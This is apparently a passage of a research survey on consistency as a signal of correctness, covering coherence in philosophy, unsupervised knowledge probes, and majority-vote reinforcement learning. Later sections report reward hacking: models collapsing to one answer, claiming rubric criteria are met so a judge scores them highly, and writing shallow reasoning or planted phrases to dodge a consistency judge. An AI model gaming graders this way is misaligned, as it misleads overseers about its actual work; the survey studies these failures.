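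One method for detecting errors measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. In tests on four models and two sets of questions, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance. This is partly true by definition, since the self-consistent errors were selected because the answers didn't vary in meaning. But a classifier that used the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUC was 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.79 for self-consistent ones.

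The models in this study answered short factual questions with no fixed rationale and only moderate randomness. With more randomness, they might have repeated some of their errors less often. A fixed rationale would probably make repeated errors more common, because the evaluator would read the same mistake each time.

Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data may cause some self-consistent errors, but they didn't test this. They found that the errors often differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is a good reason to use an evaluator from another model family, though doing so helps less with a popular misconception, which both models may have learned.

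### How much passing four follow-up questions proves

A made-up example shows how much the scattering premise matters. In it, a rationale is sound if its steps are true and support its answer, and flawed otherwise. It passes a follow-up question if the evaluator's response agrees with the rationale's original answer. Nobody checks the response or the original answer against a known correct answer.

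Suppose 70% of rationales are sound, and a sound one passes each follow-up question with probability 0.95, since the evaluator sometimes slips. A flawed one passes with probability 0.6, independently for each question. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a rationale is sound if it passes all four questions is

0.7 · 0.95⁴ / (0.7 · 0.95⁴ + 0.3 · 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.570 / 0.609 ≈ 94%

Now suppose that half of the flawed rationales contain a systematic error, like the one about the iron balls, and pass as often as sound ones do. The chance becomes

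0.7 · 0.95⁴ / (0.7 · 0.95⁴ + 0.15 · 0.95⁴ + 0.15 · 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.570 / 0.712 ≈ 80%

Asking more questions helps greatly in the first case and very little in the second.

| Follow-up questions, all passed | Chance of soundness if flawed rationales scatter | If half of them are systematic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 79% | 74% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 82% |

In the second case, asking more questions can't raise the chance that the reasoning is sound above 0.70 / 0.85, or about 82%, because the questions can't separate systematic errors from sound reasoning. The share of systematic errors is unknown and surely depends on the model and the subject. Checking against known correct answers would rule out the systematic errors that lead to a wrong answer, but a flawed rationale that reaches the right answer could still pass.

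### Coherence and truth in philosophy

Philosophers have a similar debate about whether coherence is a sign of truth. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two standard objections. One is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it's unclear why it should be evidence about the world outside them. The other is that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it.

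Some coherentists reply by comparing beliefs to witnesses, whose agreement can convince a court even if none of them would alone. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Two witnesses each name the right person 30% of the time and otherwise pick at random among the other nine. If they independently name the same person, the chance that they are right rises to 62%. If the second witness only repeats the first, the chance stays at 30%. If each witness is right only 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing, their agreement adds nothing even when they are independent.

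Agreement is good evidence of truth when the sources are independent and each is at least somewhat reliable. Four follow-up answers about one rationale come from the same evaluator reading the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources.

More coherence doesn't always make truth more likely, even with independent sources. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, set out a proof of this, related to work they had published in 2003. In their model, several sources each report a different statement. All are equally reliable, and each is more likely to report its statement if it is true than if it is false. They are also independent, so each report depends only on whether its own statement is true. For three statements, the chance that all are true after all three reports is

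a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here a₀ is the chance, before any reports, that none of the statements is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on. The value x is the chance of a report if the statement is false, divided by the chance if it is true, so a lower x means more reliable sources. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of statements:

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | All true, if x = 0.5 | All true, if x = 0.1 |
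|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 17% | 61% |
| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 15% | 65% |

The first set is more likely to be entirely true when the sources are less reliable, and the second is more likely to be when they are more reliable. But a set's coherence should depend only on how its statements relate to each other, and these relations are the same in both columns. Whichever set we call more coherent will be less probable in one of the columns. So no ranking by coherence can always put the more probable set first, even when the sources are equally reliable and the sets were equally likely to be true beforehand.

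The proof assumes that any two sets of statements can be ranked by coherence, which Bovens and Hartmann consider its weakest assumption. Some sets may not be comparable in this way. The problem also disappears for pairs of statements that were equally likely to be true beforehand.

In *Against Coherence*, Olsson (2005) argued that philosophers have widely overestimated the value of coherence. He also gave an impossibility proof for independent witnesses. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concluded that high coherence can't guarantee a high probability of truth, and that more coherence doesn't generally make truth more likely, even when other things are equal.

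These proofs rule out a general law, but coherence can still be useful in practice. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007) describes several ways for coherentists to escape both results. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, studied measures of coherence as rules of thumb for people with incomplete information. Hartmann later took a more positive view, and he and Trpin use a new measure to argue that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is missing. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulate agents that treat a drop in coherence as a warning that something has gone wrong, even if they can't tell what. Fluri and colleagues use contradictions in a similar way.

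### Looking for a model's knowledge through consistency

Machine learning researchers have tried to use consistency to find out what a model knows, as opposed to what it writes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes/no question into two texts, one answering yes and the other no. The model reads both, and a simple formula, called a probe, converts its internal activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss:

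loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from giving both texts a probability of 0.5. The loss does not use correct answers, but Burns and colleagues argued that minimizing it could still lead to the truth because few other features inside a model would be so consistent.

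In early tests, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Misleading prompts also affected CCS less. When a prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%.

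However, a probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true is just as consistent as a correct probe, so both get the same loss. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate in their tests, though they also describe how one might choose between them without correct answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much wider. Take any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The loss is then

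[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0

A probe that counts letters can reach the lowest possible loss, so it satisfies the constraint as well as one that detects truth. With a slightly corrected version of the loss, for any probe there is also another with the same loss that gives whatever answers one likes. Both results have been proved, but they show only that such probes can exist, and training might not find them.

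In experiments, CCS often learned to predict something other than the correct answer. Researchers used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance at judging the reviews, and in many of the 50 training runs its probe predicted perfectly which word was there. When the added text gave the opinion of a character named Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

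In a subtler test, the model sorted texts by topic after reading examples in which Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Alice gave no opinion on the text being sorted, but nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers she would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. Other unsupervised methods were less affected.

Stricter consistency tests might exclude features as arbitrary as "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such tests would isolate knowledge. A language model needs to represent what different people believe to predict what they will write, and a person's beliefs can be consistent too. The researchers acknowledge that the probes in the first Alice experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, so the experiment doesn't prove that the probes found a simulated belief. Probes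 trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments.

More recent methods have a similar weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. With small training sets, it can match training on correct labels. But it did no better than chance when the researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, and asked Llama 70B only which of two poems was better. They designed this test to be impossible, since the model had no way of knowing their preference. The result shows that the method can only find a concept the model already associates with the task.

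*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. Some used no labels, and others learned from correct labels on easier questions. In one test, a prompt contained a solution to a mathematics problem, and sometimes it also included a character who agreed with the solution, whether or not it was correct. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually shifted accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that agreement is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

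Another test used statements by politicians and others, with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. In a further test, the methods were about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about mathematics. Combining several probes, or adding labels from easier questions, helped only in some cases.

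Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, which might do better. But they point out that people most need any such method where they have no correct answers to check it against, for example to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways they wouldn't notice. If the method has learned to track something other than the truth, people may not find out until something goes badly wrong.

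## Training models to agree with themselves without known answers

Methods such as ACRE and Self-Consistency Sampling combine a reward for agreement with one for correct answers, which limits the harm when a model's answers agree but are wrong. Other methods reward agreement alone. They need only questions, which saves the work of collecting answers and allows training on problems that nobody has solved. These methods often improve accuracy, sometimes almost as much as training on known answers does. They can also make a mistake permanent, and in the worst case the model learns to give every question the same answer.

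### Rewarding the majority answer

The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025). "Test-time" means that the model trains on the same questions that will later test it, without seeing their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer stands in for the correct one. Each solution then earns

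R = 1 if its answer is the majority answer, otherwise 0

GRPO trains on 32 of the 64 solutions, just as it would with a real answer key.

TTRL's objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, proved that you get the best policy under this objective by multiplying the starting model's probability of its most common answer by an exponential factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The factor depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 35% of the time, one wrong answer 45% and another 20%. If the factor is e, or about 2.72, the weight of the more common wrong answer becomes 0.45 × 2.72 = 1.22, and the three weights add up to 1.77. Dividing each weight by that total gives the new probabilities. The table shows the result of this update and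 two more.

| Answer | Start | One update | Two updates | Three updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Most common wrong answer | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |
| Other wrong answer | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% |

If the first two starting shares are swapped, the same rule raises accuracy from 45% to 69% and then to 94%. On this account, training makes the model give its majority answer every time. Its accuracy on a single attempt would rise to the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote and stop there.

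The example assumes that the vote always finds the most common answer. With only eight solutions, the correct answer would win about 33% of the time despite trailing, and with 64 it would win about 18% of the time. A few lucky votes early on can put it in the lead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often this happens. When they simulated a question with two close leaders and groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. They also trained language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and the answer never changed on any of them. Early luck can make a correct runner-up win, but it can also make a correct leader lose.

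### How much accuracy improved

Zuo and colleagues trained separately on AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC (more competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table gives the percentage of single solutions that were correct before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
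| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test questions without the correct answers, it did almost as well on them as when they trained it with the answers. It also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on.

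Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on medium ones may be rambling or failing to state its answer, and voting could correct that without teaching it any mathematics. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

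Zuo and colleagues also noticed that many rewards are right even when the majority answer is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those from a real answer key. If the correct answer is 7 and the majority answer is 5, a solution that ends in 9 gets 0, just as it would with the answer key. They call this a "lucky hit". It was common because the model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total.

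The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because when the majority is wrong, the only correct rewards are zeros and every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. The benefit also depends on the wrong answers differing from one another. In the worked example, only the 20% of solutions with the less common wrong answer would get the right reward.

### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

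TTRL also raised the accuracy of the vote itself. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a vote among 64 solutions was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% afterwards. This shouldn't happen if each question only reinforces its own leading answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes the gain to all questions training the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to that question. A wrong label therefore does little damage to its own question, but many wrong labels might do harm together by pushing the weights in the same direction.

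If 100 wrong labels push a model's weights in unrelated directions, their combined effect is only about ten times that of one label, because the sum of unrelated pushes grows with the square root of their number. The sum of useful updates that share a direction grows in proportion to their number, so in a large batch the useful updates outweigh the errors.

Wilson and colleagues recorded how each response would change the model's weights and compared the total update under different rewards. They measured similarity by the cosine between two updates, which is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After correcting for sampling noise, the cosine between the update from majority-vote rewards and the update from known-answer rewards was about 1 for all five models tested.

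They then corrupted the known-answer rewards for one of the models. Reversing a random 20% of the rewards left the direction of the update unchanged. Reversing the same share by a rule, which chose the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, cut the update's cosine with the original known-answer update to 0.29. When the rule reversed about 30%, the cosine fell to −0.13, meaning the update pointed slightly away from the original. Errors that follow a pattern across questions therefore do much more harm than the same number of unrelated errors.

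Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority voting and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in its training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. Training on some questions can therefore correct the majority answer to others.

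Known answers still worked better. On all of MATH-500, the vote's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with known answers. The training runs were short, and the errors from successive updates had begun to add up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where many questions share a misconception, or where the model sees the same questions repeatedly.

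### Rewarding a rationale that keeps pointing to its own answer

An agreement-only reward can also look inside the rationale. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, noticed that sound reasoning tends to favour its final answer early and keep favouring it, while faulty reasoning wavers. Their method, CoVo, samples several rationales for a question and collects their final answers. It then cuts each rationale off after every step and calculates which of those answers the model finds most likely at that point. With T such points, numbered from 0, each rationale gets two scores:

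consistency = (number of points where its own answer is the most likely) / T

volatility = (number of the last point where another answer is more likely) / T

If a rationale has ten points and favours another answer only at points 0 and 3, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.3. CoVo rewards high consistency and low volatility, averaged over rationales with the same final answer, and adds a bonus for unusual reasoning.

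The scores separate right answers from wrong ones well on average. On CommonsenseQA, mean consistency was 0.89 for correct responses and 0.27 for incorrect ones. Training on the scores raised accuracy by a much smaller amount. These are the results on MATH-500.

| Model | Untrained, with worked examples | Known answers (GRPO) | TTRL | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.2 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
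| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.4 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.4 |

CoVo and TTRL both roughly matched training on known answers, and CoVo beat TTRL by only one or two problems out of 500. CoVo's clearer advantage is stability. Zhang and colleagues report that its rewards stayed accurate throughout training, while rewards based on majority voting were more prone to collapse.

CoVo can still reward a misconception that leads steadily to one wrong answer. Its score also takes into account which answer the model favours before any reasoning, so a rationale gets the highest score only if the model already favoured the rationale's final answer after reading the question. This is close to the opposite of the reward for causal importance, which is low when the model had settled on its answer before reasoning.

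### When every question gets the same answer

Longer training can make accuracy collapse, which is a worse problem than wrong majorities on individual questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to match the majority answer among 32 of its own solutions. On two sets of mathematics problems, this initially worked as well as training on known answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy on separate tests rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Its solutions therefore agreed with each other, and the reward jumped as accuracy fell.

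Always answering 0 is an optimal strategy under this reward, because the model agrees with itself perfectly without having to solve anything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. In a solution to a chemistry problem, the model correctly calculated that the mixture needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as the answer. Its other solutions to the problem also ended in 0, so it earned full reward.

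The collapse fits Wilson and colleagues' explanation. Unrelated errors cancel across questions, but a tendency to answer 0 pushes the weights in the same direction on every question, so a larger batch strengthens that tendency.

Collapse didn't reduce accuracy when Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the model still settled on one response, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the model soon agrees with itself on each one, and the reward then stops changing it. With a large supply of new problems, the model keeps being rewarded for further agreement, and giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to reach it.

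### What exploration can and cannot do

An obvious response is to reward variety, so that no answer takes over completely. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied how strong such a reward has to be. They found that the model always settles on one answer if the reward is weak and always keeps several if it is strong. At intermediate strengths, the outcome depends on how concentrated the answers were at the start.

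One of their rewards is a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient c times −log(the answer's share of the group). Suppose seven of eight solutions agree. Without the bonus, those seven each earn 1 and the eighth earns 0. With c = 0.6, the seven each earn 1 + 0.6 · log(8/7), or about 1.08, and the eighth earns 0.6 · log 8, or about 1.25. Training now favours the rare answer, which stops the majority from taking over. For this split, c must be above 1/log 7, or about 0.51.

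The bonus doesn't depend on whether the odd answer is right. Hwang and Hwang proved that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order of probability, so it can't correct a wrong majority. To become more probable than the leading answer, a trailing answer must first become equally probable. Because the rule treats the two answers alike, it then changes both probabilities by the same amount, and they stay equal.

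The proof covers only the average update on a single question. It leaves out chance in sampling, which sometimes lets a runner-up answer win, and the effect of training on other questions, which can correct a wrong majority answer because all questions share the same weights. The proof is therefore consistent with the corrections that Wilson and colleagues found, but it rules out the bonus itself as their source.

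Hwang and Hwang tried the bonus by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 MATH-500 problems. They chose the problems so that the model's majority answer before training was wrong on half of them.

| Measure | Before training | Majority reward | Majority reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution is correct | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 solutions is correct | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
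| Solution chosen from 32 by a process reward model is correct | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

Training with the bonus preserved many more correct answers but lost nearly all of the gain in single-solution accuracy. The preserved answers are useful only if something else can pick them out. When a process reward model chose among the solutions, the untrained model gave the best results, so anyone with a good way to choose would have done better on these problems without the training.

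### Fixing the target before training

Fixing the training answers in advance can also prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote on every question once, saved the majority answers, and trained against those. This gave about the same accuracy as voting again at each step, and training remained stable. Because the saved answers don't change, the model no longer gains by drifting towards answering 0.

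However, the saved answers include the starting model's mistakes, which later improvements to the model cannot correct. In the worked example, the target would remain the wrong answer that began with 45%. Wilson and colleagues also found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current one but produced far less of the update that known answers would have given.

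In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) kept the target fixed when training a model that answers by generating videos. The model solves a maze by showing an agent moving from start to goal, and identifies an object in a picture by painting it red. Ni and colleagues warn that rewarding agreement directly could teach the model to paint nothing, since empty masks (the painted areas) always agree. They base this warning on Shafayat and colleagues' results and don't report testing it themselves.

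The model generates ten videos for each task, and a target generally requires agreement among at least nine. The model is first fine-tuned on these targets, then used to make new targets that stay fixed during reinforcement learning.

| Task | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Marking an object, or reporting that it is absent | 48.4% | 99.1% |
| Solving a maze without an illegal move | 59.1% | 95.6% |
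| Painting a described object (overlap with the correct area, where 1 is perfect) | 0.40 | 0.58 |

On the mazes, a reward based on correct solutions reached 98.9%, only slightly more. Agreement worked well there because it was a good sign of correctness. A path that appeared in at least four of ten videos was valid 90% of the time, compared with 25% for a path that appeared in only one. Agreement was a weaker sign of correctness in the painting task, where even a pixel painted in all ten videos belonged to the right object only 65% of the time. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify mistakes that all the videos share.

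### Other remedies

Shafayat and colleagues also tried stopping training early. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers and stopped when accuracy on these peaked, which was close to the best stopping point for their other tests. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed collapse considerably, and the model did about as well as one trained on the full set with known answers. They could identify the easy problems without known answers, by how often the majority answer appeared.

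*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to judge which of two responses is better, using votes from earlier in training as well as current ones. Each judgement counts as +1 or −1. The method adds the average of the current judgements to the average of earlier targets, and the sign of the sum becomes the new target. If the current average is −0.2 and the earlier one is 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the target is +1. The method skips a question only when the two averages cancel exactly, so many disagreements still produce a target. With a further reward for critiques that resemble each other, Qwen3-8B averaged 73.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 71.7% for TTRL and 72.5% for reinforcement learning on known labels.

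Other methods are more selective about which majorities to trust. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards agreement only when the majority is strong. Self-Harmony, which *TRUER* (2026) describes, rewords each question and prefers answers that have support under both wordings.

Some remedies bring in outside information. *TRUER* trains a model to correct the rewards, using separate problems with known answers and concentrating on cases where the majority is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before the vote. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) adds known answers for a small number of questions. The gains were largest when these were the questions whose known answers would change the update most, and training still collapsed under the other selection methods. Identifying those questions exactly requires knowing the answers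 in advance, so in practice a method has to estimate which ones they are.

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Accuracy lost to late collapse | Majorities that were wrong before the stop |
| Easier questions | Early collapse | Errors on the hard questions it leaves out |
| Averaging with earlier votes | Sudden shifts in the majority | An error present from the start |
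| Ignoring weak majorities | Targets based on scattered guesses | A strong majority for a wrong answer |
| Voting across rewordings | Errors caused by the wording | A misconception that survives rewording |
| Checking with tools | Wrong majorities that a tool can detect | Errors beyond the tool's reach |
| Some known answers | Wrong majorities on those questions, and perhaps on similar ones | Unrelated errors elsewhere |

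Only the last two rows add evidence about which answer is true. The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* similarly argues that safeguards for majority voting reduce the tendency to confirm existing errors but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

### What carries over to follow-up questions

CREST avoids this problem on its training questions by checking the final answer and every verdict against known answers. The trained model can still be consistently wrong on new questions.

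The problem returns if a model writes both the follow-up questions and their answer key. For example, the model that attributes the seasons to the Earth's distance from the Sun might ask whether the Earth is closest to the Sun during the European summer and record "yes" as the correct answer. A rationale based on distance would then earn the point, and a correct one based on the tilt of the Earth's axis might lose it. If training also rewarded the model for writing questions that its rationales pass, it could learn to write trivial questions or ones whose answer is always "yes".

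Some existing methods come close to this arrangement. According to the same survey, SeRL combines majority rewards with tasks the model generates, and Co-Rewarding rewards agreement across related questions.

A model can safely write the follow-up questions if their answers come from a more reliable source, such as a program that derives them from the known answer to the original question.

Including the known answer to the original question in the reward also helps, but it can't rank two rationales that both reach the right answer. If the model wrote the answer key, their ranking would depend on the model's own beliefs.

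## Ways to score well without reasoning well, and what guards against them

Scoring against known answers stops a model from earning its reward just by agreeing with its own mistakes, but the model can still get full marks without good reasoning. Sometimes the rationale is empty or false, and sometimes the answer key or the evaluator is flawed. Several fairly simple changes to the score would help, but each prevents only some of these failures.

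### Three bad rationales with full marks

Suppose a question asks which of five bodies has the hottest surface: Mercury, Venus, the Earth, the Moon or Mars. The answer is Venus, because its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat. Here are three rationales that don't mention this.

| Type | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The answer is Venus. |
| List of verdicts | Mercury is wrong. Venus is right. The Earth is wrong. The Moon is wrong. Mars is wrong. |
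| False premises | The closest body to the Sun always has the hottest surface. Venus is the closest of the five, so it is the hottest and the others are cooler. |

An evaluator that follows any of these rationales will choose Venus, accept it in the follow-up questions and reject the other four options, so each gets z = 1 and z̃ = 5. The third contains two errors that cancel. Mercury is closer to the Sun than Venus, and the closest body isn't always the hottest.

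A good rationale might score lower than a bare assertion. Suppose it explains that Venus's atmosphere makes the planet hotter than Mercury, but never mentions the Moon. If the evaluator makes a mistake about the Moon, the rationale scores 4, and CREST will rank the bare assertion above it. The list of verdicts contains the answer to every follow-up question, so it may score highest when the evaluator is unreliable.

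No one appears to have reported a CREST model that learned to write bare assertions or lists of verdicts. CREST scores each rationale only once, before training, so the model can't adapt its writing to the evaluator over many rounds. Reinforcement learning does allow this, and it has produced a similar failure. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with a judge model that scored each response against a list of criteria. One model increasingly stated in its responses that it met the criteria instead of meeting them. When asked to derive a probability distribution, it wrote that the full derivation was present and that the response met the criteria. The judge gave this response a perfect score and gave 0.648 to another model's response that contained actual formulas.

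By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses for such claims. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, this time telling it to give no credit for claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

### When the answer key is wrong

An error in the answer key affects several parts of the score at once. If the key for the planet question listed Mercury, a correct rationale for Venus would get z = 0 and z̃ = 3, while one for Mercury would get z = 1 and z̃ = 5. Asking about more options wouldn't help, because all the expected verdicts come from the same wrong key.

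*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found wrong labels in fifteen benchmarks. In one problem, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, and the answer key lists 9. A model that reads the question carefully and answers 6 would get no reward. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged 279 of 1,047 labels (26.6%) in a medical calculation benchmark as likely errors.

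Some errors also follow a pattern. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many answer keys treat percentage growth or depreciation as linear. Such errors are more worrying than scattered typos because they could teach a model the same mistake on many questions.

When many models get a question wrong, the answer key may be wrong instead. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. In the three examples printed, the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. But a misconception shared by all the models would produce the same pattern, so a subject expert still has to check.

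### When the evaluator ignores the rationale or favours one verdict

An evaluator may answer correctly without using the rationale. CREST's evaluator always sees the question and options, and *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models often answer ARC questions correctly from the options alone. The experiments with corrupted rationales showed this more directly, since evaluators often kept their correct answers after reading bad reasoning.

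Evaluators can also favour one verdict. Phi-2 seems to have accepted nearly every option on much of ReClor, but other models favour "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts, first with two neutral choices such as "valid" or "void", then as a yes/no question. In English, the yes/no wording increased answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also favoured "no" when Braun asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. The bias therefore depends on the model and the wording, so anyone using follow-up scores would need to measure it for their own evaluator.

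| Failure | Observed or only possible? |
|---|---|
| Assertion without an argument | Observed with rewards based on written criteria, possible with follow-up questions |
| List of verdicts without reasons | Possible |
| Right verdicts from false premises | Possible, though CLARity produced right verdicts from contradictory reasons |
| Wrong answer key | Observed in benchmarks, but no one has measured its effect on follow-up training |
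| Evaluator ignores the rationale | Observed in transfer experiments |
| Evaluator leans towards yes or no | Observed, and the likely cause of Phi-2's low scores in CREST |

### How a model exploited the judge in CLARity

*CLARity* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues) starts from a problem with outcome rewards. As a model trained on multiple-choice questions from Chinese judicial exams became more accurate, the share of responses whose rationale contradicted the answer rose from 7% to 31%. For example, the model might reject an option in its reasoning and then choose it.

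CLARity takes away a point when a judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, finds such a mismatch or can't tell which options the rationale supports. Leaving out a small reward for format, the totals are:

| Final answer | Matches the options the judge found? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 1 |
| Correct | No | 0 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 |
| Wrong | No | −1 |

The judge only has to recognize which options the rationale supports, so it needs no knowledge of law or medicine. This makes it cheap to run but unable to tell a detailed argument from a shallow one. When Lin and colleagues used this reward from the start of training, the responses became much shorter and more superficial, and more of them treated the options as a group instead of discussing each one. They suggest that simple reasoning gave the judge fewer inconsistencies to find, and that the model may even have hidden complex reasoning to avoid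 penalties.

Smaller judges were easier to exploit. Measured against the verdicts of a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter judge caught 94% of inconsistencies, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge 40%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter judge 21%. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge also led to superficial responses. A program that searched for fixed phrases did badly too, because the model learned to write those phrases.

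CLARity responds by training in two stages. The first stage, which lasts about 15 steps and uses 500 questions, rewards the model for going through the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is correct, so that the judge has clear statements to check. The second stage drops this reward and instead rewards correct and consistent answers. The model then went back to discussing options as a group on some questions, but this levelled off and the responses remained more detailed.

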